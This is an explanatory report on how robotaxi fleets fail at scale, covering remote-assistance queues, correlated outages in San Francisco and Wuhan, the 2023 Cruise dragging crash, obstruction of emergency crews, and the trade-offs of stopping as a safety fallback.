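### How a help desk falls behind

Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help. Senator Edward Markey put the question to Waymo and six other companies, and all of them refused to answer, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The numbers below are therefore illustrative. The average number of busy agents is

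busy agents = requests per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600.

| 800 cars | Requests per car per hour | Seconds per request | Requests per hour | Busy agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal evening | 1 | 30 | 800 | 7 |
| Blackout | 6 | 60 | 4,800 | 80 |
| Blackout, slower answers | 6 | 75 | 4,800 | 100 |

The blackout multiplies the workload by twelve, though the number of cars stays the same. Seventy agents, ten times the number normally needed, can answer 4,200 one-minute requests an hour. If 4,800 keep arriving each hour, the backlog grows by 600 an hour. After 14 minutes, 140 requests are waiting, and a new one takes two minutes to reach an agent, which is long enough to count as a stoppage in California.

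Whether requests keep arriving at that rate depends on how the waiting cars affect traffic. A car in the queue isn't crossing junctions, so it doesn't send its usual six requests an hour. If that were the only effect, the backlog would level off at about 30 cars, because the 700 cars still driving would send 4,200 requests an hour, which is exactly what the agents can handle.

But a waiting car may be standing in a traffic lane. Other robotaxis get stuck behind it or have to pass it in an unusual way, and they send requests for help too. If each waiting car causes six extra requests an hour, the relief disappears and the backlog grows by the full 600 an hour. If it causes more, the backlog grows faster and faster. Six an hour is one every ten minutes, which doesn't seem like much on a busy street with several robotaxis. In this example, a shortage of ten agents is a nuisance if the waiting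 cars are out of the way, but it leads to gridlock if they block each other.

Agents may also answer more slowly, because a junction full of stopped cars takes longer to understand than an empty one. If the average request takes 75 seconds instead of 60, the same 70 agents fall behind by 1,440 requests an hour.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suspects that companies manage their queues of requests badly, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may spend a minute on a car that cannot move because the car in front of it is still waiting. Freeing the front car first would help both, but the company's system can identify that car only if it treats the cars as a group. Waymo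 has since told the supervisors that it now has a kind of triage for operational problems.

#### Is 70 the right number?

Waymo uses about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's account of the March hearing. The newspaper doesn't say whether that is the whole staff or the number working at any one time. Koopman estimates "a few dozen". Waymo declined to tell the supervisors the ratio of assistants to cars.

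If 70 were the whole staff rather than the number on duty, and each assistant worked 40 hours a week, about 17 would be on duty at an average moment. Either way, they presumably serve every city, and Waymo's fleet was about 3,000 cars that December. At the illustrative normal rate of one short request per car per hour, 3,000 cars would keep 25 assistants busy, so 17 could not keep up even on a quiet day. That suggests either that 70 is the number on duty or that each car needs help less than once an hour. In both cases, San Francisco could not have had 70 assistants to itself unless the other cities had none.

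#### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote assistance, so the car's safety depends partly on the quality of that assistance. He sets four conditions for it, which are that the car knows when to ask for help, the assistant understands the scene, the assistant has enough time and control to solve the problem, and wrong answers are rare. Knowing when to ask is difficult because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. To understand the scene, the assistant may need to review what happened before the call, since the live view won't show a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back. This review may take tens of seconds or more.

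During the blackout the cars did request help, but for many minutes no assistant was free. A long queue also makes misunderstandings and wrong answers more likely, because assistants who hurry will probably look less carefully. Assistants can make serious mistakes without that pressure too, since the wrong answer about the Austin school bus came on an ordinary morning three weeks later. Koopman adds that companies need a plan to bring in extra assistants when many cars need help at once.

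Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. Staff now get an alert when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there cross dark junctions without asking. This is sensible, since a twelvefold surge is very hard to cover by hiring, but it removes a human check at junctions where other drivers are also confused. It also works only if the message reaches the cars. Smith pointed out that the cars could not have received remote assistance if the outage had taken down all wireless communications, and Koopman warned in Roy (2025), *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, that an earthquake would have been much worse.

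### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all over Wuhan, in central China, one evening. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Those reports involved several vehicles, while Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, cites media reports of at least 100. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, also reports more than 100 and links the outage to a nationwide freeze on new permits a few weeks later.

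One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Jiemian News that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. Customer service didn't answer, and the app showed the trip as still in progress. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of passing traffic. The 20-minute journey took him nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

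Little is established about the cause. The police suspected a "system failure". After about half an hour, Lu's car played a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in the driving software. These statements are compatible, but Zhu based this view on many cars stopping together, which a faulty update or a failed server could also have caused. Baidu had given no public explanation when Jiemian published its report.

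Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway after its emergency call system responded. The car could evidently still drive, which fits Zhu's explanation better than a breakdown of the car itself. If Zhu is right, the cars stopped because their designers had decided that a car should not continue without a connection. Zhu thought the cars should at least have pulled over to the roadside, which is relevant to the wider dispute over what counts as a minimal risk condition.

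### Gridlock on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, San Francisco set off fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, as crowds tried to leave through it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo referred to "several" cars and blamed extreme congestion. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 were stuck for hours in the show's only parking area.

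The bridge was closed, and people in their own cars sat in the same jam for hours, so nobody can say how much of the delay Waymo caused. But the reports describe several ways its robotaxis made the jam worse.

Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. If the cars lost their connection too, which Waymo has not confirmed, they could not have contacted remote assistants. Koopman pointed out that even with a connection, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at the same time.

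Some of the cars ran out of battery. Cars stuck for hours in the same jam run down at about the same time, so this is also a correlated failure, and no remote software update can fix it. The dead cars needed tow trucks, but Mission Local (2026) reports that stalled robotaxis blocked the tow trucks too.

The robotaxis also queued behind one another. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle account of a disabled Waymo car at Lake and Arguello streets with a line of others behind it. Human drivers further back gradually realised that the line wasn't moving and drove around it one by one. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first car in such a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Waiting behind a stationary vehicle is usually correct,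 since the vehicle is probably waiting for a light, but every robotaxi in this line had the same rule and apparently none stopped waiting.

Even a few cars can fail together. Three Waymo cars blocked a residential street in San Francisco after two of them appeared to have touched and the third stopped for them. The cars that honked at each other in their parking lot had a similar problem, because every car reacted to its neighbours in the same way. Two human drivers who meet in a narrow street usually get past each other because one is less patient, or waves.

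Waymo's fix for blackouts apparently didn't help on 4 July, because dark signals were not the problem that day. In both events, an unusual situation across a whole district overwhelmed the cars, but the fix covered only dark signals, the kind of situation that had already happened.

The city responded by restricting robotaxis at its next big event, Fleet Week, a naval festival on the northern waterfront. From 9 to 11 October, they could not pick up or drop off passengers near the water between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. each day. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* lists the boundaries, which included Fisherman's Wharf, much of the Embarcadero and the whole Presidio. Taxis and ride-hailing cars with human drivers were exempt. Officials said they based the limits on "lessons learned" from 4 July, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*.

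An exclusion zone keeps driverless cars out of an area, so they can't block its roads, whatever their software does. It is less convenient for passengers, and riders who switch to human-driven cars still add to the traffic. It also works only for scheduled events. In a blackout or an earthquake, the city would need the company to clear an area within minutes, when the roads and phone networks may be failing.

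### Faulty updates and cyber attacks

If a software update broke something the cars use constantly, such as lane keeping, testers would probably notice within minutes. A fault that appears only in uncommon situations is harder to catch. The school-bus fault was one of these, and the update that introduced it had reached most of the fleet before the first known violation. Stopped school buses are spread across a city and a school year, so the cars didn't all encounter them at once. If the fault had instead affected how the cars handle heavy smoke or a lost satellite signal, hundreds of them might have failed in the same hour.

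A company can reduce this risk by leaving part of the fleet on the previous version for a while, so that the cars don't all have the same new fault. But those cars keep the old faults, including any that the update was meant to fix, and the engineers have to maintain two versions.

An attacker could also exploit these shared systems. Someone who took over the update system could in principle reach every car, and someone who took over remote assistance could send the cars false information. Neither San Francisco's blackout, which began with a fire, nor the Wuhan outage is known to have involved an attack. But both showed that an attacker could do damage just by stopping the cars. An attacker might do that by cutting the cars off from the company or flooding remote assistance with requests. Riley Walz and his friends filled a street with empty Waymos without hacking anything.

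To limit the damage, engineers can design cars to reject any update that lacks the company's digital signature. They can also separate the driving computer from the parts that communicate with the outside, and restrict what a remote command can make the car do. Waymo's remote assistants answer questions but don't steer, so an intruder in that role would have less power than one in a system that allows remote driving. This protection is only partial, since a single wrong "No" from an assistant sent a car past a school bus in Austin.

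Attacks are also harder to forecast than accidents. An operator can use records to estimate how often a city loses power and staff accordingly, but an attacker can wait for the worst moment, such as an evening when a storm has already filled the queue for remote assistance.

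## When does stopping, the standard precaution, cause harm?

The Waymo cars that stood at San Francisco's dark junctions in December 2025 were waiting for confirmation from a remote assistant, because the company preferred a delay to a possible crash. Most driverless systems follow the same logic. When a sensor fails or the software can't make sense of the scene, nobody on board can take over, so the car usually stops. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and on most streets a short halt does little harm.

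This stopped state is called the minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, SAE's document on the levels of automation. The name is misleading because the remaining risk may be large, and stopping differently might have reduced it further. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that J3016 requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and states that safety is outside its scope.

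### Where a car can stop

Cruise was a San Francisco robotaxi company, mostly owned by General Motors (GM). In January 2024, it sent the California Public Utilities Commission two investigations of its worst crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Exponent's analysis includes the scale Cruise used to choose how a car would respond to a malfunction. A car with a trivial fault kept operating as usual until the end of its shift. The four more serious levels are listed below, with the risks that remain after each response.

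| Condition of the car | Response | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot | Miles of traffic with a weakened system |
| Fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road | The manoeuvre itself, past cyclists and people at the kerb |
| Partial loss of the main driving functions | Slows to a stop while steering clear of places such as intersections | A blocked lane, reached with limited abilities |
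| Total loss of the main driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane | Rear-end collisions, blocked traffic, a passenger stranded among moving cars |

The more impaired a driverless car is, the more disruptive its stopping place. Stopping in the lane takes little sensing or steering, so it suits a badly damaged car, but it leaves the car where it obstructs traffic most. To block fewer streets, a company has to let impaired cars drive further before they stop.

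The scale also depends on the car being able to detect what is wrong. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in good working order incorrectly identified what had just happened to it.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

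| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
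| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
| +3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| +5.8 | The mismatch between the wheels triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet from its first stop |

The car's first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. It set off again because of two errors. The collision software worked out the location of the impact from the objects the car had been tracking just beforehand. At that moment the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the prescribed response to a side impact, which ranked as less severe, was to get out of traffic by stopping in the outermost lane.

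The car was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software didn't treat the car's position as a valid place to stop, and it drove on. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, despite the first error.

The system had also lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect the pull-over, because Cruise's software treated any object it hit as a person unless it was a vehicle or similarly large. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car never detected that someone was underneath it, although her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view the whole time. It stopped only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, and otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

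Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking the instant she landed in its lane, and judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had earlier warnings. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time, and it didn't treat a collision in the next lane as a reason to slow down. They disagree partly because Exponent mostly asks what a typical driver could have done once the Nissan had hit her, while Koopman asks what a careful design would have done several seconds earlier.

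There is no dispute about the second movement. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks a brief wait for them would have been justified, despite public pressure to keep streets clear. He suggests this pressure may help explain the design, since people had sharply criticised Cruise when its cars blocked traffic in earlier incidents. This is conjecture, but it fits Exponent's finding that Cruise created the manoeuvre to get cars away from active traffic.

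### What the recall changed, and what became of Cruise

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because, it said, they could try to pull over after a collision when they should stay put. Cruise said that with the new software the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. Staying still would have prevented the dragging. The recall did not cover the car's failure to react when the Nissan hit the woman.

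Nobody learned how well the repair would have worked in a driverless service, because California's DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and Cruise had then paused driverless operations everywhere. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, noting that Cruise had gone out of business. The agency had collected 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, and in all five the car had taken evasive action.

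Koopman thinks Cruise's handling of the facts did it more damage than the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At the meeting, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video over a poor internet connection and then waited for questions. Quinn Emanuel criticised this severely but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on the blackout, noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions (Smith (2024)).

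Later events cast doubt on the finding on intent. Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence the agency's investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, but not the crash, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

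### Fire engines and ambulances

Cruise's car did its worst harm by moving. Emergency crews more often complain about cars that stand still.

San Francisco's fire department has 31 internal reports of trouble with driverless vehicles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). An officer has to write each report, so the total probably misses many short delays. The department's Mariano Elias described fire engines that ended up "nose to nose" with a Waymo car. The car stops when it detects the siren, which is right at the side of the road, but a car directly in front of the engine needs to move. The fault is in how the car responds to what it detects, much as in San Antonio, where a Waymo car detected the flood and drove in anyway.

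Elias said crews drive around the car if there is room. They can also scan a QR code on it to report the problem, but this works only some of the time. Even when they reach a remote assistant, the car may not move. Smith says the car's software might reject every option the assistant recommends, and he thinks the industry has paid too little attention to this.

In 2026, emergency officials in San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA that the fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding", with cars freezing on active roads and committing traffic violations (Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*). In September, Trevellyan reported a similar concern in San Diego (2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

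San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, was less critical, telling ABC7 in July that the companies needed to do better but that the city had seen improvements over the last couple of years. He and the emergency officials may both be right, because a growing fleet can block more crews even if each car does so less often. As with the school buses, only a count of the cars' encounters with crews would separate the effect of fleet growth from the change in each car's behavior.

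That month NHTSA told developers to make the problem an engineering priority. It warned that driverless vehicles that cannot deal safely with first responders endanger the public, and it required the companies to propose solutions at meetings to be held by the end of July. Waymo had already made some changes after the blackout, including the alerts and triage it described to San Francisco's supervisors. Those changes deal mainly with requests from its own cars and do little for a fire crew facing a single car that has stopped in the wrong place.

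### New duties for operators

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires operators to staff a telephone line for emergency officials and to fit each car with a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter beside the car can talk to a remote employee. Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic notice to keep out of an area, and the company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Police can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket.

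San Francisco's dispatchers had spent much of the blackout on hold, and the telephone line addresses that problem. The two-minute rule has a more basic limit, because it obliges the company to give the order, but a car in a jam or without a phone signal can't carry it out. Three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymo cars were stuck in such a jam in the Presidio.

Texas now requires robotaxi operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and has strengthened its oversight of their fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Paramedics can learn from such a plan whom to call and how to move the car, but the plan doesn't by itself make the car less likely to block the road.

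In July, San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan proposed a fee to recover the city's costs when a driverless vehicle blocks an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. Her office hoped the fee would take effect before the end of the year.

### Should a stop in a live lane count?

None of these duties changes the definition of a minimal risk condition, which a Level 4 system must reach without human help. If any stationary position qualifies, a car can meet that requirement by stopping in the middle of a junction. Smith has argued for four years that SAE should add a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify.

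He would judge such a car by what it does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a real minimal risk condition, it is Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", he thinks it is arguably only Level 3, the level at which a system relies on a person to take over when asked. A company would then have trouble claiming that the car needs no driver. SAE may instead rename the minimal risk condition a "mitigated risk condition", which would be more accurate but wouldn't change what the car has to do.

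Smith's comparison with a human driver avoids the risk that a floor could push damaged cars into moving when they shouldn't. A flat ban on stopping in traffic would have required the Cruise car to do roughly what it did. A human driver who has just hit somebody, or whose engine has died, stops where they are, while one who meets a dark traffic signal waits their turn and drives on. The same test would therefore keep the Cruise car still and get the Waymo cars through most of San Francisco's dark junctions.

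The test is vague, though, and a regulator would probably need something more measurable, such as a maximum waiting time that varies by location. A human driver can get out and look under the car, which a driverless vehicle can't do, so it should sometimes wait longer than a person would.

Part of the developers' case for caution is that a wrong choice at a junction can kill someone, while most stops delay other people by a minute or two. Waymo described its cars' requests at dark signals as a check that a car "makes the safest choice". The Austin school-bus incident of January 2026 supports the company's position, because the danger arose when the assistant gave the car permission to go.

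### The trade-off

The argument is about the threshold for stopping. Suppose the software can estimate, for each uncertain situation, the chance that driving on will lead to an error such as a collision, and it stops the car if that chance is above the threshold. A lower threshold means fewer driving errors but more stops.

Suppose a car faces 10,000 uncertain situations. In 9,000 of them the chance of an error is 0.1 percent, in 900 it is 1 percent, and in 100 it is 10 percent. If the car never stopped, it would make 9 + 9 + 10 = 28 errors on average.

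| Car stops when the chance of error exceeds | Stops | Expected errors | Extra stops per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never stops) | 0 | 28 | – |
| 5% | 100 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The first hundred stops are a bargain, and the last nine thousand prevent only nine errors. The best limit depends on how bad a stop is compared with an error. If stopping costs S and an error costs H, the car should stop when

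chance of error × H > S, or chance of error > S ÷ H.

If one error is as bad as 200 stops, the car should stop when the chance of an error exceeds 0.5 percent. In front of a fire station, a stop might be ten times as harmful, so an error would be only as bad as 20 stops. The limit would then rise to 5 percent, and the car should stop in 100 of the 10,000 situations instead of 1,000. A single limit for every street will therefore be wrong on some streets, and a car that can't recognize a fire station will use the wrong limit there.

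The formula also shows how a company's incentives can distort the choice. A collision brings lawsuits, recalls and perhaps a suspended permit, while other people bear most of the harm from a blocked lane. A company that counts only its own costs will set the limit too low and stop too often. A fee like Chan's would make the operator pay for some of the harm that stopping causes. Too high a fee would create the pressure that Koopman suspects was behind Cruise's hasty pull-over.

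The example treats stopping as free of driving errors, although other vehicles can run into a stopped car. It also leaves out correlated failures, in which many cars stop at once.

Developers can also reduce how often a car must choose between proceeding and stopping when it is uncertain. They can improve the software so that it handles more situations reliably, or provide remote assistants who respond quickly. Both are expensive, whereas lowering the threshold only requires changing a setting.

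Crash statistics cover the collisions that companies have to report, but not the delays that stopped cars cause. If a car holds up an ambulance for five minutes and the patient dies, there is no collision to report, and the death certificate will probably name a heart attack. In the example, a company that moved from never stopping to the most cautious setting would cut its expected errors from 28 to zero, and its crash record would not show the 10,000 stops. California's count of stoppages fills part of the gap, but it counts a two-minute halt in front of a fire station the same as one in an empty side street.

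## How do other road users change their behaviour around driverless vehicles?

If a driverless car reliably stops for anyone in its way, a pedestrian can cross sooner, and an attacker can hold the car in place. Engineers can test how a car reacts to people much more easily than they can test how people will react after living with thousands of such cars for a few years.

### The crossing game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian weighs the benefit of crossing quickly against the chance of injury or death (UC Santa Cruz, *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*). Millard-Ball points out that pedestrians usually give way even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the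 driver may be drunk or distracted.

A short formula captures the argument. Let T be what the pedestrian gains by crossing now, C the loss if the car doesn't yield, and y the chance that it does yield. Then

expected gain = T − (1 − y) × C,

and stepping out pays when 1 − y is smaller than T ÷ C. For example, let T be 20 seconds of waiting and let C be 2 million seconds, or about 23 days of the pedestrian's time.

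| Chance that the car yields | Expected loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20,000 seconds | −19,980 seconds |
| 99.99% | 200 seconds | −180 seconds |
| 99.999% | 20 seconds | 0 |
| 99.9999% | 2 seconds | +18 seconds |
| 100% | 0 | +20 seconds |

Twenty-three days is a low estimate of the harm from being run over, and a higher one would move the break-even point even closer to 100 percent. This pedestrian still waits on the kerb if drivers yield 99.99 percent of the time, but she has reason to cross in front of a car that practically never fails to yield. She would need many thousands of crossings to tell the two apart from experience, so her decision depends on what she believes about the cars. She probably gets that belief from friends and online videos as much as from what she sees on the street.

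Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians in a city of driverless cars could cross with impunity, as long as the cars had room to brake, and that cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane. The cars would then be slow in dense city centres. For example, a car at a steady 25 mph covers a kilometre in about 90 seconds. If ten people step out along the way and each delays it by eight seconds, its average speed falls to about 13 mph. He told The Register (*Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians*, 2016) that not everyone would assert their rights like this, and that the cars would still be viable in cities, though slower.

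He also sees a benefit, since walking would become more pleasant. Cities could protect traffic speeds with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or give the streets over to pedestrians and move drop-offs to the edge of the centre.

Real robotaxis do not always yield to pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen cases in which Waymo cars drove on as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. But Fowler also wrote, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, that he could have made the cars stop by darting into the street. The crossing game depends on cars stopping for people who step straight in front of them, which a car can do even if it does not stop for people who wait.

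### Experiments with pedestrians

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a version of the game of chicken with a real self-driving vehicle, a small single-passenger one. Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides the approach into squares. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle both choose to go slow or fast, and if neither gives way, both receive a penalty measured in seconds. In this model, the best strategy for each is to become more likely to yield as they get closer, but never certain to.

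Twenty-seven volunteers made 20 crossings each, or 540 in all. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger held a switch that cut the power when released. The volunteers had to step on every floor tile to match this pace. Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contested moments and the vehicle won the rest.

That split is weak evidence that people take advantage of robots, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which would tend to even out the results. The vehicle was also programmed to compete, so the experiment couldn't show how people behave around a car that always gives way.

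The collision penalty, C, that best fitted the volunteers' behaviour was only 3 seconds, although Soni and Fox would expect people in real traffic to put it at something like millions of seconds. At 3 seconds, the formula predicts that people will step out to save 2 seconds even if the car fails to yield 60 percent of the time. The volunteers had little reason to fear a collision, given the walking-frame pace and the safety switch. Earlier virtual-reality studies, in which a simulated car could hit the participant, also found implied penalties lower than one would expect on a real street.

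An incidental result may be the most relevant to Millard-Ball's theory. The passenger had to use the emergency stop switch three times, and each time the volunteer admitted to deliberately testing the passenger. The volunteers said they would not have been so aggressive without the switch. Three incidents are very few, but these people behaved as the theory predicts once they trusted that something would stop the vehicle.

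### Eye contact and hand signals

On narrow streets, people often settle who goes first with a glance or a wave. In an essay from before the first robotaxi services, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described how this works in his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before stepping out, pedestrians there look for a sign that the driver has seen them. In a busy shopping area nearby, they sometimes stop and wave through a driver who has waited patiently, and they repeat the signal if the driver doesn't respond. Brooks expected people to stop doing such favours for cars that couldn't acknowledge them. He also expected some people to tease the cars by pretending to step off the kerb.

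Researchers have since recorded this kind of confusion with real self-driving cars. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). In one video, two parents waiting at the kerb with their children wave a car on. The car instead stops beside them for 11 seconds, then moves off as the family starts to cross, and they jump back. Because each side yielded to the other, the encounter was more dangerous than if either had gone first.

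Brown later filmed self-driving cars in the United States and found that they hesitate for a long time at four-way stops. Sometimes a car sets off at the same moment as another driver, then stops again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that self-driving vehicles should set off promptly when people make room for them.

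These recordings can show how an interaction goes wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because enthusiasts chose what to film and upload and the researchers looked for moments of trouble. The cars in the 2023 study also ran software that is now several generations old.

Human drivers may exploit a driverless car's hesitation. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), an interview study, one rider said the robotaxi doesn't dare to compete for lanes and that "other cars dare to cut in front of it". Another remembered a car that kept letting others go and stood still for more than half an hour. Riders notice such moments more than uneventful ones, though, and can't tell whether the other driver would have cut in front of a cautious human too.

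People may be cautious around driverless vehicles at first. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) who took five Waymo rides in San Francisco that June noticed pedestrians and drivers keeping well clear of the car, apparently unsure what it would do. If this caution fades as people get used to the vehicles, a study from a fleet's first months in a city will underestimate how boldly people behave later.

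Waymo partly makes up for the lack of eye contact with a roof display that shows pedestrians the car is yielding. Waymo (2024) describes the symbols as easy to interpret. The display lets a pedestrian know that the car has detected her, but it doesn't help the car interpret her wave.

### Crashes from behind

If driverless cars confuse the drivers behind them by stopping unexpectedly, those drivers should run into them more often, and early crash reports seemed to fit this. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018), an early attempt to deal with the problem, notes that human drivers caused most of the reported accidents, but that the test cars' own driving may have contributed.

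The best comparison so far suggests the opposite. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. By this measure, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

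These two figures explain why robotaxis appear in so many reports as the car in front. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so human drivers are in each position about equally often. Over a distance in which human drivers would strike 100 times and be struck 100 times, Waymo's cars would strike 9 times and be struck 60 times. They would be the struck car in 87 percent of their rear-end crashes, even though they had fewer of both kinds. According to the Auto Service World summary of the study, Waymo's cars were the striking vehicle in only about 14 percent of their police-reportable crashes of all types. Being hit by others in a high share of its crashes therefore does not prove that a robotaxi's driving provokes them.

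The question isn't fully settled. A hesitant car at a junction would probably cause light, low-speed taps, most of which would be too minor to meet the threshold for reporting to police. ScienceBlog's summary of a different analysis, covering Waymo's crashes up to January 2025, mentions a slight increase in how often other vehicles in Phoenix hit the cars from behind. Both datasets also end before Waymo's cars began to drive noticeably more assertively.

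### Obstruction, harassment and arson

A pedestrian in the crossing game wants the car to stop briefly, but some people want to keep it stopped. Riley Walz's pranksters did this by ordering 50 cars to one street, but one person can do it by standing close to the bumper.

In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo car for six minutes while Doug Fulop and two other passengers were inside. The man screamed at them for "giving money to a robot". Waymo's support staff told them to stay in the car and did not drive it away remotely, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. The car drove off by itself once the attacker had moved far enough away, and the police came later. After the attack, Fulop stopped using Waymo at night.

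A human driver might have edged forward or reversed. Letting the car do the same would mean trusting software, or a remote employee with a few camera views, to decide when it can move towards a person at close range. The Cruise crash showed how badly such a decision can go wrong. Letting the car retreat when its sensors detect a clear way out would be safer, but this is only a partial remedy because a crowd can block that route.

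Another passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on e-bikes surrounded it and tried to open the doors. He felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his phone or wallet. The car's cameras were also recording. Recordings can make an attack riskier for the attackers if the police use them, though they did little to help Fulop during the six minutes he was under attack.

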